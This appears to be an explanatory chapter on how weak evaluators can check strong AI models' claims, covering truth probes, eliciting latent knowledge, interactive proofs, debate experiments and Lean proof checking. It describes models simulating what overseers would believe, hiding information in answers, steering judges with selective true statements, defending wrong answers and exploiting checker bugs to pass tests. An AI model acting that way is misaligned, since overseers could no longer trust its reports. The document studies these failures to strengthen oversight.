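The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises this. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Before training, the method also removes the average difference between yes statements and no statements, because otherwise the probe could simply learn to recognise the word "yes".

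Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to answer incorrectly. These results suggested that a model can represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one.

But the formula has no term for truth, so a probe can satisfy it by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a city. Both terms are zero if the probe gives 1 to the yes statement and 0 to the no statement when the question mentions a city, and does the reverse when it doesn't. The method works only if truth is the most prominent property of this kind in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this was an unstated assumption of the original method.

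*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that the assumption can fail. The researchers took film reviews and added, at random, a sentence saying that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes often detected Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

A probe meant to detect truth would be least useful here if it detected opinion instead. Suppose a model has a prominent representation of what experts believe, and the probe picks that up. Expert belief and truth nearly always coincide on questions with known answers, so the probe would score very well when tested on them. It would then classify a correct refutation of the experts as false.

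*Cluster-norm* proposes sorting the activations into clusters and adjusting each cluster separately, so that a distraction such as Alice's opinion has less influence on the probe. This can remove a distraction that divides the examples into clear groups, but it doesn't show that the remaining signal is the model's own knowledge.

More recently, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) connected probes with stated confidence. It reports that one direction in a network's activations carries a well-calibrated estimate of whether the model's answer is right, while another carries the confidence the model will state. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so the models' stated confidence had little to do with the better internal estimate. When the researchers altered the activations to make the stated confidence match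 the internal estimate, calibration error fell substantially.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* also suggests that the signal exists before calibration training, and that training mainly improves how the last layers of the network turn it into words.

These results are a good reason not to treat stated confidence as the best evidence a model can provide. But if a network has thoroughly learned a repeated falsehood, its activations may represent it just as they represent true statements. Even a perfect probe would show what the model has learned, and the evaluator would still need to find out whether it is true.

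### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), researchers at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why even that limited goal is hard to reach. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the security camera will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond appears safe.

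The actions may be too complicated for people to follow. One plan might let a thief take the diamond while a fake picture in front of the camera shows it still on its pedestal. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some form represent the fake picture and the theft, although people watching the video see only a diamond.

A natural solution is to add a second part, the *reporter*, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple cases where they are certain what happened. But at least two kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. The *direct translator* outputs what the predictor represents as true. The *human simulator* outputs what a person would believe after watching the video.

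| What happens | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers on every case that people can label, so no test on those cases can show which one training has produced. If people sometimes label cases wrongly, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes, so training favours it over the direct translator.

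Suppose a medical model has worked out that a standard treatment does not help. A direct translator would report this. A human simulator would say that the treatment works, because doctors would conclude that from the evidence they can follow. Its answer would reassure the doctors, and they would have no reason to look further.

Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would learn to translate the predictor's internal states, since the predictor already represents what is going on. Weak-to-strong generalisation rests on a similar hope, that a strong model trained by a weaker supervisor will outperform that supervisor. But Christiano and colleagues want a method that would work however the predictor reasons, so they reject any proposal for which they can describe a plausible case of failure.

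### Proposed answers and their counterexamples

One group of proposals is meant to provide better labels. People could devise tricks that fool other people and then label those cases, because they would know what really happened. The human simulator would get some of these cases wrong if it imitated an ordinary observer, but training could produce one that imitates an ideal observer who thinks of every trick a person could invent. That simulator would get these cases right but still miss tampering that exploited physics unknown to humans.

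AI assistants could help people understand more of what the predictor has learned. But a network may learn to predict something much more easily than any human or machine can explain it. A system might predict how proteins fold long before anyone could get it to explain why, and the unexplained part could allow tampering that people can't label.

People might even adopt the predictor's whole way of modelling the world. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", just as a description of every atom in the room would not include the word. People could then predict very well with the model and still not know how to answer the question.

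Another group of proposals accepts the same training data and penalises features that the human simulator is more likely to have.

| Penalise a reporter if it | Reason it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| is complex | The human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning | Translation could be even more complex if the predictor is large and reasons very differently from people |
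| needs a lot of computation | The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating people may take little computation if the training cases are easy |
| relies on the last stages of the prediction | The human simulator needs the finished video | A thief may disable the camera before deciding whether to steal, so what people will believe is certain before the facts are |
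| works with many different predictors | The human simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | It could check which predictor it is attached to and answer nonsense with any other |
| gives inconsistent answers across cases | The human simulator considers each case separately | It could learn to produce whatever looks consistent to people |

These counterexamples vary in strength. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of training cases in which honest translation would take less computation, and they consider the last counterexample far from conclusive. Consistency checks are more promising here than they were for forecasts, because they only need to make dishonesty harder than honesty.

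In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Each winning proposal survived the counterexamples already on the list, but the organisers then described further counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

One popular idea was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with another task, because a true account of events should be useful. But an untruthful reporter can also be useful. It could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, and the second AI could learn to decode it.

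Another prize went to a proposal based on gradual change. In a series of thefts, the thief might put up the fake picture a little faster each time until, on the tenth attempt, it goes up between two frames of the video and nobody can see it happen. The human simulator then suddenly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", although what happens in the room has barely changed. Training could penalise such jumps, but it is hard to define a small change from inside the predictor. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its internal state but reverses the facts, so an honest reporter would have to jump too.

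Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which tries to detect when the predictor has an unusual reason for predicting that the camera will show a diamond. It does not need a reporter that can answer every question. In ordinary cases, the predictor makes this prediction because the diamond is there. If the same prediction arises in a different way, such as through a change to the camera, the evaluator gets a warning.

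These counterexamples show that a method could fail in some conceivable system, but not that it fails in the systems people build. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at about 50%.

Some experimental evidence supports a more hopeful view. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually recover the correct answer from the network's middle layers even when the model gave the wrong one. The best method closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe. The second figure is more relevant because evaluators would have to train a probe on easy questions and use it on hard ones.

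The experiment was an easier test than the vault, however. The researchers knew the right answers to the hard questions too, so they could see when the probe failed. The models had also learned to give the correct answer whenever Bob was absent, which may have kept it easy to find inside the network. A model always rewarded for agreeing with its evaluators would not have had this training.

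## How can a weak checker test a strong claimant?

A model's internal states can at best show what it has learned, so an evaluator still needs a way to test the claim itself. For some claims, the evaluator can do this while knowing far less than the model.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. She will be right every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers he should believe her.

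He still can't see the colours, and he hasn't had to trust his friend. The test works because he knows the right answer to each question, and she can know it only by telling the balls apart. He has to keep the coin toss secret and make sure that neither ball has a scratch, which she could use instead of the colour to pass the test.

### Checking a product without multiplying

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a similar test for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a great deal of arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies A by B and claims that the result is C:

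A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]  B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]]  C = [[4, 4], [10, 9]]

Each inner bracket is a row. The last number in C should be 8, but the checker doesn't know that. The checker picks a column r of random 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C is the true product, the two always match.

| r | B times r | A times that | C times r | Error exposed? |
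|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Yes |

Two of the four choices of r expose the error. For matrices of any size, at least half of the choices do. If C has a wrong entry in some column, changing the corresponding entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the difference can't be zero both times. Each random trial therefore misses an error with probability at most 1/2, and 20 trials all miss it with probability at most about one in a million.

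Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the usual way takes a billion multiplications. One trial takes about three million steps, so 20 trials take about 60 million.

A correct product always passes, so passing 20 trials gives a likelihood ratio of at least a million in favor of the claim. An evaluator who gave the claim a 1% probability beforehand should now give it about 99.99%. To judge a model's bare assertion, the evaluator had to estimate how often the model makes false claims, but this test's error rate follows from arithmetic and holds however clever or dishonest the model is. But the model must submit its answer before it has access to r. If it had r = (1, 0) in advance, it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass that trial.

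### What an interactive proof guarantees

Both tests are *interactive proofs*, question-and-answer procedures in which a weak *verifier* tests the claim of a strong, untrusted *prover*. Such a procedure must be *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and *sound*, meaning that a dishonest prover has only a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

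A theorem from 1992, IP = PSPACE, shows that a fast verifier can use such a procedure to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. ("Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) For example, a prover could convince the verifier that the first player can force a win at Reversi on an enormous board, without listing all the possible games.

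The proof turns the claim into a series of statements about polynomials, such as x³ + 2x. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than 10 points. If the verifier tests the prover's polynomial at a point chosen at random from a million, a false polynomial has at most a 10 in a million chance of passing. The random point serves the same purpose as the random column in Freivalds' check.

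The theorem assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake and that the prover can't predict the random choices. It also puts no limit on the prover's computing power, so even an honest prover might need an impractical amount of time. In *doubly efficient* versions, an honest prover does a practical amount of work and the verifier does much less.

The verifier also needs an exact description of the computation, which is harder to supply when part of it depends on human judgement or a web search. Computer scientists call such a source an *oracle*, because the verifier can ask it questions but can't see how it produces the answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) explain that IP = PSPACE does not extend to computations that consult an oracle. They quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which considers such an extension necessary for interactive proofs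 to be relevant to AI safety.

### Letting an opponent find the weak point

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, which adds a second prover:

1. Two models give opposing answers to a question.
2. They take turns to support their own answer and attack the other.
3. Each exchange narrows the dispute to a smaller point.
4. A judge who could not have answered the original question decides the last point, and the winner earns the reward.

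Suppose one model gives £3 million as the total of 1,024 invoices, and its opponent disputes this. The first model must then give a total for each half of the invoices. If the two totals don't add up to £3 million, the judge can see that immediately. If they do, but £3 million is wrong, at least one of the two totals must be wrong too, and the opponent picks which one to dispute. The process repeats on that half. After ten rounds only one invoice is left, and the judge can read it.

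In theory, debate can settle the same very large class of problems as a single-prover interactive proof, even when the computation consults an oracle. But Chen and colleagues point out that this requires two equally capable models, one of which argues for the truth. Irving and his co-authors hoped that training would lead a model to argue for the truth, because lying should be harder than refuting a lie, but they acknowledged that it may not always be.

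Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits and a judge that could see only a few pixels. Two programs that saw the whole image claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 89%, compared with 59% when the pixels were chosen at random. Neither program could fake a pixel, so the experiment tested only how well debaters choose true evidence.

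### When neither side can find the flaw

The opponent in the invoice debate can add up each half and see which total is wrong. In other disputes, an honest opponent may know that an argument fails without knowing where.

Suppose a model claims that a 600-digit number is prime because no smaller number except 1 divides it. Its opponent knows from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. If the number is the product of two large primes, only one of them lies below its square root. The first model splits the range from 2 to the square root in half and says that neither half contains a divisor. The opponent knows that one half does but has to guess which. It would need about a thousand correct guesses in a row to reach the divisor. After one wrong guess, the disputed range contains no divisor, and the honest opponent loses.

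In this example, the opponent could show the judge its own test, but many claims have no such test. For those claims, a dishonest model only needs an argument with so many plausible steps that nobody can find the flawed one, and it need not be able to find the flaw itself. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated-argument problem* in 2020.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability instead of having to pick out the false one. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. In the example, the estimator could say that one half of the range contains a divisor and give each half a 50% chance of containing it. A prover who doesn't know where the divisor is can do no better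 than chance by disputing either figure.

This works only if small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Suppose an argument has a thousand independent steps, all of which must be true. An estimator that is certain of every step will be certain of the conclusion, but one that gives each step a 99.9% chance will give the conclusion only a 37% chance. The judge would have to distinguish 99.9% from 100% on a single step to know which estimate was right.

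### Doing without an honest opponent

Chen and colleagues tried to check a computation that consults an oracle without a second model. No method can do this efficiently for every such computation. If the result depends on every one of a million human answers, the verifier has to check them all. They therefore studied *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. One of their protocols works like this:

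1. The model runs the computation and records every question it asks the oracle, with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change the record later.
3. It proves, by a method that already exists for ordinary computations, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks some of the recorded questions at random and asks the oracle for the answers.

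Suppose the result would stay the same even if up to 5% of the answers changed. Then if the model's result is false, more than 5% of the recorded answers must be wrong. The protocol checks 40 answers at random, so the chance of missing every wrong one is at most 13%. Checking 270 lowers that chance to below one in a million. These limits are the same whether the computation used ten thousand answers or a billion.

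A second protocol needs only one question to the oracle if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. A false record would then disagree with the oracle almost everywhere, so checking one random point is enough. People can convert any database into this form, but there is no obvious way to do the same for human judgement.

Many important claims are not robust. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. A proof is similar, since one invalid step can ruin it. They suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer of several people, could make many tasks robust. This would protect against a careless reader, but a random sample of passages will probably still miss a single bad one.

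Whoever runs a model can save its state and restore it later, which an interrogator can't do with a person. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this ability to question a model. The verifier asks a question, returns the model to the saved state and asks a different one. The model has no memory of the earlier question, so it can't adjust its answers to fit together.

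Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint, so the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this useful because recent results found by AI, still under review, challenge some assumptions behind cryptography. But the guarantee fails if the model can keep information somewhere the verifier doesn't restore.

One test of the protocol used handwritten digits. A classifier took up to 67 million six-pixel samples of an image and used each one to vote on whether the image showed a particular digit. The prover claimed that most votes were yes. The verifier queried the classifier only about 80 times, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result.

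That demonstration shows more about how much work checking takes than about how useful it is. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority without the prover by sampling about 80 votes. They also selected images with a clear majority, and the prover was an ordinary program, not a language model.

### When the checker is a person

In all these theorems, the verifier carries out every check perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for people who make mistakes and get tired.

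Their main example is a conference organiser who asks a model for a schedule without conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, then picks one at random and asks the model for the records that show the schedule meets it. If a speaker named Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser can see the conflict by comparing those two entries, whatever the model says about them.

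If J is the number of requirements and c is the chance that the organiser carries out a check correctly, a schedule with one conflict passes n random checks with probability at most

(1 − c/J)ⁿ

With 100 requirements and a 90% chance of checking each one correctly, it takes 332 passed random checks to bring the chance of missing a single defect below 5%. Checking the whole list would be quicker. An honest opponent who had noticed Lee's conflict could point to it, and the organiser would need to make only one comparison. Random checks don't depend on finding such an opponent, but they are slow when a single defect could be anywhere.

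Freivalds' check suits a person better because each trial has at least a 50% chance of exposing any error. Zhang and colleagues compare five trials with multiplying the matrices directly. Under their assumptions about how tiring the work is, the chance of accepting a false product is at most 3.3% with the five trials and 6.2% with direct multiplication. The chance of accepting a true product is at least 91% with the trials and 94% with direct multiplication. The trials' figure is lower because every extra check gives a person another chance to make a mistake. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, its maximum chance of accepting a false product would fall to 3.4%, almost the same as with the trials. They haven't tested any of this on people.

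Dividing an argument into pieces has also worked poorly in practice. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

A weaker language model could do the questioning instead. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one model answered multiple-choice questions and a second model challenged its reasoning. They counted how often the second model accepted the original answer unchanged. The likelihood ratios in the last column follow from those counts.

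| Test | Answering model and checker | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

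GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The ratio of 12 is very uncertain because it is based on only two accepted errors. On the harder exam, Claude Haiku's approval was no evidence that an answer was right, and may have been slight evidence that it was wrong.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), which studies the same kind of questioning, attributes its strong GPQA results to chemistry and physics, where the checker knew enough to keep challenging the other model. Unlike Freivalds' check, which uses a fixed test with a known error rate, this method depends on the checker's own knowledge, which is insufficient for the hardest claims.

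Zhang and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet to defend wrong answers on GPQA Diamond. Claude Haiku accepted 6.1% of these, and 9.1% when Sonnet was told that the checker was a smaller model. Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's honest mistakes (15%), possibly because those were on hard questions, whereas Sonnet defended wrong answers on all 198 questions, including many that Haiku could probably have answered alone.

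Developers can also train a model to give answers that are easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate, while other models tried to fool the verifier with wrong ones. People working under time pressure also found the solutions easier to check. This training makes the reasoning easier to read, which helps only if the reader checks it.

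### What happened when people and models judged debates

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model or person argues for an answer unopposed. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people judge questions about a long story they could not read, with advice from people who could. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help.

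These experiments favoured debate in two ways. The judge could not see the story, so a second debater could help just by quoting a passage the first had left out. Some consultants also had to defend a wrong answer they would not have chosen. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage too. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no effect when weak models judged problems they could see in full.

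Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model, the judge, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge on how well it identified both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

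| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, and the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for correct solutions stayed about the same. This matters for unwelcome claims because a critic that made the judge more suspicious of everything would also have made it reject more correct solutions.

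Elasky and colleagues think debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge must check what the critic says. Without a critic, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, this fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the others had said. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the results can't show which one matters more.

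Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. An evaluator can therefore get most of the benefit by asking for one independent critique and checking its objections.

An objection from such a critic is more informative than its approval, because the critics seldom invented faults in correct solutions and most of their mistakes were approvals of wrong ones. We would expect this when the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the solution. For a claim at the limit of the best model's ability, there may be no better critic. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the stronger system improved.

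Recent evidence about human judges is scarcer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. People's accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it (p = 0.028). Weaker AI judges improved in some settings and got worse in others. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where people's accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the p-value of 1.0 does not support this. Comparing people's beliefs before and after a debate also can't show whether a single honest adviser would have helped them as much.

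### Steering a judge with true statements

A debater may influence the judge's other beliefs even when the debate reaches the right verdict. Suppose two models debate whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and it does. The model arguing that it does could take all its examples from trials of one company's version. Every statement would be true and the verdict correct, but the judge might come away with an unjustified preference for that company.

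*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this mathematically. In its protocol, one model gives the probability of each successive step of a computation, and the other can challenge any figure. The verifier can only estimate the true probability from samples, so it has to tolerate small errors. A model can therefore shift its figures slightly to convey information about some other subject. The amount of information in each round may be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

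In Holland and colleagues' analysis, the verdict is always correct, and they did not test whether real judges were misled. They propose that the opponent also look for small errors that persist over several rounds. This limits the strategy they describe but doesn't stop a debater from choosing which true things to say. An evaluator who wants to know more than the answer to the debated question should not assume that the transcript is a balanced account of the subject.

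### Tasks that nobody knows how to specify

The single-prover protocols have a more basic limit. Their verifier needs a description of the computation, even though it is too weak to carry it out. Tasks that nobody knows how to do have no such description, so Chen and colleagues list them as an open problem. If a model recommends a research programme to cure a disease, nobody can write down the computation that would show whether the recommendation is right, and asking the model more questions doesn't change that.

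But the evaluator doesn't need to know how the model found its answer. Freivalds' check works on a product from any source, because the definition of multiplication determines which product is correct. An evaluator can also check a mathematical proof without knowing its source if the proof is written in a language with fixed rules for deciding whether each step is valid.

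## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

A mathematical proof can be broken into steps so small that a computer can check each one without understanding the subject. *Formalisation* means translating a statement and its proof into a language that allows this. AI developers mostly use *Lean*, a programming language and proof checker, with *Mathlib*, a shared library of definitions and theorems. When Lean accepts a proof, an evaluator learns that one exact statement follows from a few basic assumptions, however unwelcome that statement may be. The evaluator still has to check whether it is the statement people care about.

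### How Lean checks a proof

The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. In Lean, it takes two lines:

```
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime := by
  sorry
```

In words, for every natural number n there is a number p such that p is larger than n, p is prime and p + 2 is prime. The last line should contain the proof. The word "sorry" is a placeholder that lets people write a statement before they can prove it, and Lean issues a warning wherever it appears.

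Lean treats a statement as a specification and a proof as a program that meets it. A proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove that some number has a property, one supplies the number and a proof that it has the property. Checking a proof means confirming that every part has the right form to fit the next, which takes no mathematical insight.

People and AI models rarely write out every step of a Lean proof. They use commands that find and fill in the steps, such as "ring", which proves routine algebraic identities. Lean expands these commands into a complete proof and passes it to the *kernel*, the small part of the program that decides whether each step is valid. If a bug in a command or a wrong guess by the model produces an invalid step, the kernel should reject it. An evaluator therefore needs to trust the kernel, but not the model or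 most of Lean. Longer proofs take the kernel more time, but it checks every step, whereas checking a random sample could miss a single bad one.

In ordinary mathematics in Lean, the steps of a proof start from the rules built into the kernel and three axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. The third lets them pick a member of any non-empty collection without saying which.

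### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't tell whether a statement means what its author intended. Here is the conjecture again with one symbol changed, and this time with a full proof:

```
theorem twin_primes_wrong :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime :=
  fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The arrow means "if … then", so this version requires only a number p such that *if* p is larger than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. Zero always works, because it is never larger than n and so neither p nor p + 2 has to be prime. The proof is valid, but it establishes nothing about twin primes.

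A definition can also go wrong without raising an error. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean will accept algebra that treats this nonexistent number as 0.

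Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every definition of this general kind, whether the defined object exists. They conclude that no AI can translate all mathematical text faithfully. This result concerns the worst case, and people can still check a particular statement if it is short and uses familiar definitions.

Mistakes like these turn up in real projects. In 2025, a newcomer to the Lean forum announced a formalisation connected with the Riemann Hypothesis as "verified without sorry" (González, 2025, *MENTA v6*). Within minutes, someone replied, pointing to a line in the code labelled as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about.

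Meta made the same kind of error on a much larger scale. In spring 2026, it claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues report that a Lean user examined one book in which Meta said it had formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one that was formalised accurately. Other AI models had done most of the checking for accuracy.

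### What else has to hold

Even if the formal statement is right, a hidden assumption or a fault in the checker could let a false proof through. On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The table adds two related risks.

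| What must hold | How it can fail | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement says what people claim | A wrong symbol or definition | Specialists read the statement and every definition it uses |
| The code proves that statement | The code changes the statement or redefines one of its terms | A comparison program checks the theorem against a separate, trusted copy |
| The proof assumes nothing extra | An added axiom, or a "sorry" | The command "#print axioms" lists every assumption |
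| The kernel is sound | A bug makes it accept an invalid step | Other people write their own kernels, in other languages, and run the same proof |
| The code can't tamper with the checker | Lean files can run programs while they compile | Lean exports the finished proof as plain data, which a separate checker reads |

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list of assumptions matters. The security firm found a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. Under the function's logical definition, a part taken from far beyond the end of the text is empty, but the compiled version, which computers run directly, returned the whole text. The firm used this mismatch to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the firm could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean displayed its usual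 blue tick marks.

The kernel was not at fault. To use the compiled function, the proof needed an extra axiom stating that compiled code gives correct answers. Anyone who ran "#print axioms" would have seen it listed beside the three standard axioms. The Lean team merged a first fix about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

Kernels can have bugs too. Hindustan Times notes that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Agreement between these kernels is better evidence than agreement between language models trained on the same texts, but it would not reveal a flaw in the rules that all the kernels implement.

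These safeguards matter more for AI proofs than they did for human proofs. A system that keeps trying until Lean accepts its code may find a bug before it finds a proof. Similarly, models trained by Wen and colleagues learned to pass easy tests with faulty programs.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying he believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, those other points all have real part 1/2. This would tightly limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

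There were good reasons to doubt him. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Anthropic was also about to make its stock market debut. The newsletter thezvi reports that 35 days earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said the problem needed something beyond current AI and might take until 2050.

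Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, rather than a paper that anyone could referee. The code also covered a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. By his account, he steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports his admission that he was not yet an expert in those steps and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

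The statement was the easiest part to check because Alpöge had not written it. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The definition is, in effect, that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll had also used their formalised theory to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if the basic definitions were badly wrong.

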